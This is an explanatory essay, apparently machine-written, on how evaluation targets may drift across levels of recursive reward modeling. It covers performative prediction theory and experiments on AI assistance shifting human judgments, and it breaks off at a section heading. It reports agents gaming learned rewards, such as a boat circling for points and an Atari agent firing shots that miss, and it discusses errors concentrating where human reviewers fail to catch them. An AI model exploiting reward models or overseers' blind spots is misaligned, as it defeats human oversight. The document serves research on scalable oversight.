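# Target drift across levels of recursive reward modeling

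## How recursive reward modeling works and what its target is

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge well unaided. A person trains a first AI agent using their own judgments of its work. That agent then helps the person judge the work of a more capable agent, which helps with the next one, and so on. Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out the method at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It is a form of scalable or amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists it among the proposed mechanisms for such oversight, alongside AI critics and debate between AI systems.

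Every agent after the first learns from evaluations that an earlier agent helped to produce. If that help biases the evaluations slightly, the next agent learns the bias and then helps evaluate the agent after it. Over many rounds the bias might fade, accumulate or be amplified, and Leike and colleagues did not claim to know which.

### Reward modeling

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually favors actions that earn more of it. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most real tasks have no built-in score, and a carelessly chosen substitute can teach the agent very bad behavior. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike recalled an agent that OpenAI had trained to score points in a boat-racing game.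 The boat never finished the race because it kept circling in a lagoon, hitting buoys that reappeared and gave it points each time.

Reward modeling replaces the hand-written score with a learned one. The user looks at samples of the agent's behavior and gives feedback, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict the user's judgments, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. In the 2018 design, both kinds of learning run at the same time, so the user keeps seeing the agent's current behavior and can correct the reward model's mistakes. Chatbot developers use a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It requires fairly little human labor. According to Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, for about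 300,000 episodes using about 50,000 human comparisons.

Leike and colleagues base the whole research direction on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They support this mostly by analogy: most people can work out what others want, and machine learning can handle other fuzzy concepts, such as what counts as a picture of a cat, given enough labeled examples. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a simulated figure has done one.

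Peer review is some of the better evidence for the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike's 2022 essay points out that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than a thousand hours to write and perhaps twelve to review, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Reviewers are clearly responding to something, but it may not be quality, because reviewers who share a prejudice will also agree. The claim also has clear exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and buyers of nutritional supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory. Leike adds that work built to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work.

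### The recursive step

At level 1, the user trains agent 1 by ordinary reward modeling on a task simple enough to judge directly. At level k, the user trains agent k with agent k−1 as an assistant. The assistant might supply background information, summarize data, interpret what happens inside agent k, or solve a sub-problem that the user has split off. The user reviews this material and gives a verdict, called an assisted judgment. A reward model learns to predict the assisted judgments, and agent k trains on its scores. Once agent k is good enough, it can serve as the assistant at level k+1.

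Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes fantasy novels. To train it directly, the user would have to read a whole novel for each evaluation. Instead, the user first trains an assistant, also by reward modeling, to summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace character development and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks deals with one aspect of the book and takes far less writing than a novel, and most educated people could do it. The user then judges the novel from the assistant's reports, and the agent learns from that judgment.

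The assistant's job is different from that of the agent under evaluation, and it has to be simpler and narrower or the scheme gains nothing. Leike describes a simpler version of the scheme in the discussion under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the post that announced the proposal on the forum LessWrong. In this version, an agent proposes a plan and an assistant names the plan's largest weakness. The human decides whether it is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly.

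In the interview, Leike used the design of a computer chip to explain how he would start on a new task. He would first list what he cares about in a chip, such as its speed and how it handles heat, and assign a helper to each. The helper on heat would produce a document. If he could not judge that document either, he would break its evaluation down in the same way, and keep going until he reached jobs that a person can judge directly. Training then starts with those jobs and works upward. Consulting this tree of helpers and people about everything the main agent does would be impractical, so a single reward model learns to predict what the tree would conclude. Leike guessed that a depth of three or five would cover a lot of tasks. Beyond that, people may no longer know how to break the evaluation down, and an agent would have to propose the breakdown.

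As k rises, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues picture the user's contribution becoming more abstract and coarse-grained, with automated systems filling in the details once the user trusts them. This lets one person oversee work that no person could read through, which is the point of the method. But it also means that when k is large, agents do most of the evaluation, using standards that came out of earlier rounds.

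### The induction argument and what it needs

The 2018 paper calls it an important open question whether errors accumulate. A narrow assistant's mistakes might lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train. Or developers might be able to make the process self-correcting, for example by using several assistants at once or by training agents to look for such mistakes. A year later, Leike explained how errors could accumulate. Each level may be less accurate than the one below it because its training signal is slightly off. He added that his team had not yet done much work on the question.

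Leike and colleagues argue that if the errors can be bounded, one can show by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with the user's intentions. The base case is that agent 1, whose work the user judged directly, is aligned. The inductive step is that if agent k−1 is aligned, then agent k, trained with its help, is aligned too. If both hold, every agent in the series is aligned, however long the series is.

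No real agent is perfectly aligned, so "aligned" in this argument has to mean something like "off by no more than a certain margin." Each step must then start from an assistant within that margin and produce a new agent within the *same* margin. If the margin widens slightly at each step, every step looks harmless, but the last agent can still end up far from where the first one began.

The step has another gap, because an aligned assistant, meaning one that does its best to help, can still leave the user with a wrong verdict. Suppose the assistant summarizes a 600-page novel faithfully but misses that the villain's motive in chapter 30 contradicts chapter 4, and the user approves the book. Over thousands of such verdicts, the novelist learns to write books whose faults don't show up in summaries, even though no one in the chain had bad intentions.

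In the LessWrong discussion, Paul Christiano, whose iterated amplification is a more general scheme of the same kind, listed the conditions for preserving alignment. Combining an agent with helpers must preserve it. Training a new agent on the resulting judgments preserves it only if the overseer is "smart enough" relative to that agent, and the helpers must make the overseer that smart. Recursive reward modeling fits this framework, so at every level the assistant's help must keep the user's judgments accurate on the harder task and on the outputs that training actually produces.

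Leike concedes that this would fail for a drug designed by a system that predicts human biology in great detail but can't explain its predictions. Even with an equally capable assistant, people could not tell whether the drug was safe, and clinical trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. In 2022 he answered that recursive reward modeling "won't scale indefinitely" and only has to scale far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. He also wanted people to judge each piece of assistance separately before relying on it, so that a chain of human judgments runs down to the lowest level. This is a real safeguard at low levels, but at higher levels people need assistance to judge the assistance, so their judgments again depend on the earlier agents.

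### Where distortion can enter

The target can drift in several ways even at a single level, starting with the choice of what to evaluate. If the user asks for reports on plot, grammar, character and prose, nobody checks whether the novel copies scenes from another book. Leike and colleagues warn that the new agent might push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction, so the breakdown has to be exhaustive. They hope to have one agent propose the breakdown and another identify what is missing, but this moves the problem to agents that people must also train and judge.

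The way the assistant presents its findings also matters, regardless of whether it is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant and varied what it displayed. People relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. The experiment covers only one level, with no further agent trained on the verdicts.

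The user's own judgment can be wrong even without outside influence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews documented psychological biases that may affect people who rate AI output. Raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, which might explain why reward models favor flattery, and tired raters may assume that longer answers are better. In the 2018 discussion, the researcher Wei Dai raised a more basic worry, that human judgment is only known to be sound in a narrow range of familiar situations and may fail once an AI system takes people outside it. Leike agreed that this was important but said it was out of scope for the paper under discussion. This is a major omission because the method is meant to extend human judgment to unfamiliar situations.

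The reward model adds errors of its own when it fits the verdicts badly. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison from nine Atari games, in which the learned reward tracked the true score well in some games, such as Beamrider and Q\*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. But a reward model's error rate is a poor guide to how far it will misdirect the agent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings of outputs do no harm in training and some even help. Measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually predict the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but they can still predict it poorly.

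The agent's exploitation of errors in the reward model probably does the most damage. In the Atari game Hero, players score by shooting spiders. Leike described an agent that stood close to a spider, fired, and turned away so that the shot missed. The reward model gave a reward every time, as if the shot were about to hit. In another Atari experiment, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model rose while its true score fell sharply.

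The known remedy is to keep a person in the loop who sees the trick and gives it a low rating. In the recursive scheme, though, the person sees the agent's work largely through the assistant, so the remedy only works on tricks that the assistant reveals. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do alignment research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that shared weights and training data may make different systems' errors more alike. Leike and colleagues mention that the agents in their hierarchy may share parameters or even be copies of one another. An assistant that is a near-copy of the agent it reports on could easily have the same blind spots.

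### Target, reflective intent and drift

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, wrote down the structure of reward modeling in two formulas, and they help to pin down what an agent at a given level is learning to pursue. The reward at step i is

Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

where the reward model M scores the current state Sᵢ on the basis of all the feedback data D so far. The data come from

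Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; Θᴴ)

where G is whatever process turns the agent's past states S and actions A, together with the human's preferences Θᴴ, into feedback. The preferences do not appear in the formula for the reward. They reach the agent only by way of G, and in the recursive version the earlier agents are part of G.

The *target* at level k is what training at that level in effect pushes agent k to achieve. It depends on the user's preferences, but also on the assistant, the user's state of mind that day and the quirks of M. The target can differ from the user's *reflective intent*, which is what the original user would want from the task after adequate information and thought, without distortion by the assistants. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper sets a similar standard for a single verdict. Amplified oversight should yield feedback as good as the human could give if they understood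 all the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit.

*Target drift* occurs when the gap between the target and the reflective intent grows or changes direction from one level to the next. The gap can change direction without growing, for example if the target goes from favoring novels that are too long to favoring novels that flatter the reader. In Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, R stands for an imperfect reward signal and R* for the true one, which nobody has access to. Recursive oversight uses assistants trained on R to build a better signal R′, then R″, and so on. The hope is that each new signal comes closer to R*, but under target drift the gap widens or changes direction instead.

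A *fixed point* is a target that another round of the recursion would leave unchanged. Each level normally has a different task, so we can't meaningfully ask whether two levels, such as a spelling checker and a novelist, have the same target. To apply the idea, we can hold the task fixed and imagine successive rounds of novelists, each judged with the help of an assistant descended from the previous round.

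Drift is different from incompetence, though the two are easy to confuse. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for an agent's failure to do what its reward model rewards, perhaps because training stalled. A clumsy novel by an agent trained toward the right standard is an example, and more or better training should improve it. But better training makes the result worse if the standard itself is wrong. Incompetence at one level can also cause drift at the next. An assistant that is bad at its job overlooks flaws, which changes the user's verdicts, so its errors at level k−1 become part of the target at level k.

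Users also change their minds, often for good reasons. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people who needed criteria to grade AI outputs but also needed to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were, and calls the result "criteria drift." *iRULER* (2026) similarly reports that when people applied their own scoring guides to real pieces of writing, they found logical flaws in the guides and sharpened them. None of this is target drift. If a user learns from the tenth novel that pacing matters more to them than they had thought, they have come closer to their reflective intent, and updating the target to match improves it.

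*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how far shifts in what people care about are genuine and how far they are reactions to the outputs people happen to see. The two are not always easy to tell apart. In recursive reward modeling, the assistant has a large influence on what people see. If a user comes to care about pacing because every report led with it, the user may have learned something, or the assistant may have steered them. The test is whether they would still endorse the change after seeing what the reports left out.

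Rising approval does not prove that a system is improving. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that acceptance scores can go up while errors are reinforced, and that graders can grow more permissive without any gain in the systems they grade. For some tasks, even defining a test is hard. Leike gave the example of a book of moral philosophy, where real progress would mean that he changed his values in the right direction, and he did not know a good way to evaluate that.

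Over many levels, the series might settle on what the user would want on reflection. It might instead settle on something else, with each assistant helping the user to approve exactly what the previous one helped them approve, so that the novels come out brisk, spotless and hollow however many rounds are added. Or it might never settle, and the standard for a good novel would keep changing as long as training continued. The outcome depends on how much of one level's gap the assistant carries into the next, and on how much new distortion each level adds.

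## A numerical example of distortion passed from level to level

The way carry-over and new distortion combine is easiest to see when the gap is a single number. Take the successive rounds of novelists again, and suppose that only one thing can go wrong: the target gives brisk pacing more weight than the user would give it on reflection. Call the excess weight at level k d(k), and let

d(k) = a·d(k−1) + b, with d(0) = 0

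The carry-over a is the share of the previous level's gap that the assistant passes on. The new distortion b enters at every level regardless of what the assistant does, perhaps because tired users like short chapters. The starting value is zero because level 1 has no assistant to inherit from. The numbers are hypothetical, and in practice a and b would be unlikely to stay constant from level to level.

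The gap is b at level 1, ab + b at level 2, and a²b + ab + b at level 3. In general,

d(k) = b(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹) = b(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a)

The last form doesn't work at a = 1, where each level simply adds b and d(k) = kb. If a lies between 0 and 1, aᵏ shrinks toward zero and the gap approaches b/(1 − a). With b = 0.02, the gap develops like this:

| Carry-over a | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Level 20 | Limit |
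|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.176 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.319 | 1.146 | none |

At a = 0.5, the gap has almost stopped growing by level 5, when it is about twice b. At a = 0.9, it takes dozens of levels to settle near ten times b. At a = 1.1, each level adds more than the one before, and the tenth adds 0.047, more than double what the first added.

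Leike guessed that three to five levels would cover a lot of tasks. At level 3, the last three rows of the table are within 0.012 of one another. Even a runaway process has drifted little by then, which is reassuring for anyone who plans to stop there. But with only three levels of data, a process that will settle would be hard to distinguish from one that won't.

The limit b/(1 − a) is a fixed point, because a gap of exactly that size stays the same at the next level. When a is below 1, the recursion is also a contraction, so the starting gap matters less at each level. At a = 0.5, two series that start 0.5 apart are only about 0.0005 apart after ten levels. But every level adds the bias again, so a series can converge on the wrong target.

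The same formula gives the smallest margin m for which the induction argument works. A step keeps the gap within m only if am + b is at most m. If a is below 1, this means m must be at least b/(1 − a), and if a is 1 or more, no margin works. With a = 0.9, the induction works for a margin of 0.20 but fails for 0.10.

Developers could lower the limit by reducing either a or b. Starting from a = 0.9 and b = 0.02, either halving b or cutting a to 0.8 lowers it to 0.10. The limit rises steeply as a approaches 1. With b still at 0.02, it is 0.40 at a = 0.95 and 2.0 at a = 0.99.

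All this assumes that b stays the same when a changes, which may be too pessimistic. If all the new distortion came from the user's own part of the judging, it would shrink as the assistant took over more of the work. If b were 0.04·(1 − a), for example, the limit would be 0.04 for every a below 1. But some new distortion, such as the reward model's misfit, has no obvious reason to shrink this way.

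### Bias and random error

So far b has pushed in the same direction at every level. Suppose instead that the new errors are random and independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. At a = 1 they partly cancel and their variances add, so the typical gap after k levels is 0.02·√k. After ten levels that is 0.063, compared with 0.20 under constant bias. The random gap takes a hundred levels to reach 0.20, by which point the gap under constant bias is 2.0. At a = 0.9 the random gap levels off at about 0.046, less than a quarter of the limit under constant bias.

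Collecting more verdicts at each level also reduces random error, but it does not remove a bias that the evaluators share. If they all like short chapters, ten thousand verdicts will give a very precise estimate that is still skewed toward short chapters.

The cancellation argument assumes that errors at different levels are independent, which is doubtful in a real series. Models that are near-copies of each other tend to share blind spots, and an oversight that recurs at every level acts as a constant b, even if it first arose by chance.

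### Several aspects, and carry-over that rises

The user depends on the assistant more for some aspects of a novel than for others. Anyone can check spelling on a sample page, so carry-over there might be 0.1. The user learns whether the plot is consistent over 600 pages almost entirely from the assistant's report, so carry-over there might be 0.95. With b = 0.02 for both, the gap in spelling tends to 0.022 and the gap in plot consistency to 0.40. Averaging the two carry-overs first gives 0.525, which would suggest a limit of 0.042, but the actual average of the two gaps is 0.21. A single figure for dependence on the assistant can therefore be badly misleading. In the long run, nearly all the error is in the aspect the user is least able to check.

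In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) arrives at the same recursion by studying predictive models that influence the data later used to retrain them. In his basic case, the outcome is α times a "stable signal," which doesn't depend on the model, plus a times the model's current prediction. Retraining then converges to α/(1 − a) times the signal if a is between 0 and 1, and there is no fixed point at a = 1. When a varies across inputs, so does the multiplier, and the end result need not be proportional to the signal.

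Aspects can also affect one another. A misleading report on the plot might make the user misjudge the characters, or vice versa. Suppose each aspect keeps half of its own gap and picks up 60% of the other's. On its own, a carry-over of 0.5 would shrink each gap at every level. But if the two gaps start equal, each is multiplied by 1.1 at every level, as the bottom row of the table shows. Hardt proves that a linked system like this converges from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of its matrix of carry-overs are below 1 in absolute value. Here the eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.1, so the condition fails.

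Carry-over probably rises with k too, since the user does a smaller share of the evaluation at higher levels. Let a be 0.5 at level 2 and rise by 0.05 per level. The gap is then 0.047 at level 5, 0.090 at level 10 and 0.235 at level 15, by which time a has passed 1. Up to level 5, the gap grows by less at each level, so a plot of those levels would show the curve flattening. From level 6 onward, it grows by more at each level.

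The gap can grow without limit even if a stays below 1 at every level. If a = 1 − 1/k at level k, for example, the gap is b(k + 1)/2, which grows half as fast as when a = 1. A fixed ceiling below 1 keeps the gap bounded. If a never exceeds 0.95, the gap can't exceed 0.40.

One of Hardt's results might help developers measure carry-over. If a is constant, developers can calculate it from three successive models by dividing the second change in the gap by the first. In the table's second row, the gap goes from 0.020 to 0.038 to 0.0542, so a is 0.0162/0.018, or 0.9. In principle, developers could do this by comparing the reward models from three rounds on the same set of novels. They wouldn't need to know the user's reflective intent, because it cancels out when they subtract one target from the next. The method fails when a changes between levels. In the example with rising carry-over, the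 first three gaps give an estimate of 0.65, although a was never above 0.55 in those levels.

Even with a constant a, the method can't reveal how far off the target is. Write T(k) for the target and R for the reflective intent, so that d(k) = T(k) − R. The recursion becomes

T(k) = a·T(k−1) + (1 − a)·R + b

We can work out a and the sum (1 − a)·R + b from how the targets change, but we can't separate the sum's two terms. This means we can't tell a bias that enters at every level from something the user wants.

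This also makes Hardt's more hopeful conclusion less reassuring. In his example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining eventually settles on quality, because only quality doesn't depend on the model. In recursive reward modeling, the part that doesn't depend on earlier agents includes the bias b as well as the user's real wishes. As a approaches 1, the weight on R shrinks toward zero, so unless b shrinks as well, the bias makes up a growing share of that part.

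### Performative prediction

Hardt's recursion is a special case of a more general theory. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave its name to predictions that change what they predict. In its opening example, a bank thinks an applicant may default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the results, it trains on data that the model has shifted.

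Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of the data once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. There are two natural objectives.

- A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other θ has a lower expected loss on data from D(θₛ). Retraining on the data that θₛ produces gives θₛ back, so it is a fixed point of retraining.
- A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when each θ is scored on the data from its own D(θ).

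Repeated retraining can converge to a value other than the optimum, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is how strongly the forecast moves the coin. The forecaster predicts 1/2 + θX and is scored by squared error. If the forecast had no influence, the best choice would be θ = μ. Because it does, each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. This is the carry-over recursion again, with ε as the carry-over, and it converges to μ/(1 − ε), while the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε).

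When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast does not influence it. Retraining moves θ from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248 and on toward 0.25, where the forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster has θ = 0.333. It is systematically wrong, predicting 83% while the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but its expected squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.1875) because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and lopsided coins are easier to predict.

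Suppose the coin is replaced by a reader who, after proper thought and without any influence, has a 70% chance of preferring the brisker of two drafts. The stable reward model leaves the reader at 75%, and the optimal one leaves the reader at 77% while predicting 83%. Neither gets back to 70%, because both definitions score a model on the verdicts people give after the model has influenced them. The reader's original preference counts only to the extent that it still affects those verdicts. If anything, the optimal model is more worrying, since one way to reach a low loss is to make people's tastes simpler.

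Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under conditions on the loss and on how strongly the parameters influence the data. The loss must be β-smooth, which means its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. It must also be γ-strongly convex, which means it curves upward at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ, so each round of training has a single best answer. The data must be ε-sensitive, which means a change of one unit in the parameters shifts the data distribution by at most ε. This shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

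Under these conditions, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. This factor corresponds to a. If ε is below γ/β, the factor is below 1, so retraining is a contraction and every starting model converges to the same stable point. With finite samples, the models end up in a small region around the stable point and stay there, much as the random errors leveled off at a = 0.9.

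If any one of the conditions is dropped, the result can fail. In one counterexample, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. The carry-over model also alternates at a = −1, where the gap goes 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0. This could describe a user who overcorrects, marking fast-paced books down after hearing that the last assistant favored pace.

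Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. The choice between them therefore matters less when the model has little influence on the data. But the bound doesn't limit how far either one is from the answer the unshifted data would have given.

### Where the theory stands

Much of the recent work deals with strong influence, where εβ/γ is above 1. At a = 1.1, the carry-over model still has a fixed point, −0.20, but retraining moves away from it. With many dimensions and limits on the parameters, even finding a stable point becomes hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when εβ/γ is just above 1, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient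 solution. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly, so the difficulty isn't only due to retraining being a crude method.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by using several models at once. Their method works with any "no regret" learning algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time matches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight. If developers keep all the models the algorithm produces and pick one at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable, however the data change in response to its predictions. In the alternating example, a stable mixture would choose at random between a prediction just above one half and one just below.

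In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) then reduce the number of models that developers must deploy to find such a mixture. They call the older requirement of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice," since doctors and schools often act on whether a score passes a threshold. But their own method needs a convex loss, and the loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its parameters. They also give a non-convex case in which every mixture stays well short of stable. And for a mixture of assistants, stability would only mean that its predictions fit the verdicts it helped to produce.

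The gap between theory and practice is wider for agents that learn by reinforcement. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply the framework to repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this setting, a reward model is stable if it stays the same after developers train an agent against it and retrain it on the agent's outputs. They point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the agent's best behavior. The sensitivity condition therefore generally fails, and the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

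A possible remedy is regularization, a penalty that keeps each round of training from moving too far. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) study agents whose behavior changes their own rewards and surroundings, and prove that retraining converges if the penalty is large enough. For a toy environment with ten states and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives a penalty nearly four million times a weighted sum of the sensitivities. A smaller penalty may well work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that regularizing until retraining converges can eliminate the equilibria worth reaching.

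Most of these results assume that people's response is a fixed function of the model currently in use. But in recursive reward modeling, a user who has read forty brisk novels may have different tastes by the next one. A "stateful" version of the theory covers this case by letting the data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining still converges in this version under suitably stronger conditions.

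Changing tastes can also produce many equilibria, which is impossible in the one-number model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users who pick their favorites from a system's outputs while their tastes drift toward what the system typically produces. If the system then trains only on their picks, every possible output has an equilibrium in which the system produces only that output and users' tastes match it completely. The system converges to an output that starts with a large enough advantage. Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source leaves a single equilibrium, which the system approaches from any starting point. In recursive reward modeling, the closest equivalent of that outside source is people's unassisted judgments, which become harder to get at higher levels.

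Almost none of this theory has been tested on real data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responds to a range of deployed models. Most experiments add an invented population response to an existing dataset. For recursive reward modeling, it's at least possible to measure one step directly, by giving people an AI assistant's output and recording how much their verdicts change.

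## How far AI help moves human evaluators' judgments

Carry-over depends partly on how far an assistant moves the user's judgment toward its own. To measure this, researchers need three judgments of the same item: the AI's, people's without help, and people's with help. Suppose readers give a draft 5 out of 10 for pacing, the assistant gives it 9, and readers who see the assistant's score give it 7. The help has moved the readers' score halfway to the assistant's. If the draft deserves a 9, the readers have become more accurate, so the shift isn't necessarily a distortion. For recursive reward modeling, it also matters whether the shift persists after the help is removed, and whether anyone trains another model on the shifted judgments.

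### Reviewing an AI's suggestions

Some of the largest shifts occur in tasks with no clearly right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations, mostly about COVID vaccination in New York, with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism." Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without help, majorities chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. When annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain the increase, because annotators who saw the suggestions worked no faster than those who didn't and did about as well on simple comprehension checks.

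The change was large enough to alter what a reader would conclude. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

Majority voting may have enlarged the shift. If help raises each annotator's chance of accepting a suggestion from 40% to 70%, and the five annotators decide independently, the chance that at least three accept it rises from 32% to 84%. A reward model trained on majority verdicts could therefore learn a bigger shift than any single annotator showed.

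Schroeder and colleagues did not train another model, but they did score GPT-4 itself by treating the aided labels as correct. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones. A developer who tested an assistant this way might wrongly conclude that it was ready for the next level.

Some of the shift may be learning. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that the crowdworkers had missed, and some workers may have refined their standards as they worked, as in criteria drift. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that makes such changes easier to trace. When users mark a model's output as wrong, the tool prompts them for a reason and saves the case, so they can test later versions of the model's instructions on both old and new cases. In a study with 16 people, the tool led to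 more specific instructions than a baseline, and the model's behavior came closer to what participants intended. A similar archive could show users of recursive reward modeling where their standards had changed, so they could decide whether they endorse the change. But an AI proposes the test cases in this tool, so it still influences which outputs shape the user's standards.

### Right and wrong help

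Researchers can tell whether AI help improves or distorts people's judgments when the questions have right answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. When asked the questions directly, the model got three in four right.

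Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with the model's help, but they still did slightly worse than the model alone. They also moved toward its answer when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to 82% if it was right, or 69% if it was wrong.

Half the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They moved less toward the model's answer than the others and did better when that answer was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

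In 72 cases, participants answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. A more consistent model would give participants fewer contradictions to find.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers access to the web and more time. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 similar questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever participants confirmed one claim in an answer, they took this as support for the whole answer.

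The freelancers averaged 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also received AI-written research questions. Ten people who did the research without any AI help averaged 73%. Scores varied less in the two assisted groups, with standard deviations of 6 and 4 percentage points, against 12 for the unassisted group. Two unassisted people scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people with help. Ten people are too few to show that the help held the best evaluators back, but the narrow spread is what we would expect if most people deferred to the same answers.

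The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues show that AI help can improve people's verdicts without making them less accurate where the AI is wrong. On 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. Their accuracy was eight points higher where the AI's own verdict was right and no lower where it was wrong. In a later round, when raters had more practice, this evidence no longer helped. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those without help.

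AI advice can also lead people to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points and the share of correct answers by about 18. Raising the stakes did not significantly change either effect. This matters for reward modeling because a wrong judgment trains the reward model on a false label, while a skipped comparison only leaves it with less data.

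Evaluators miss some kinds of error much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the task's definitions. Those with a favorable view of AI missed more errors, and people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors were due to the AI. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people accept an AI's errors most often when they are least able to check its work.

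### After the AI is gone

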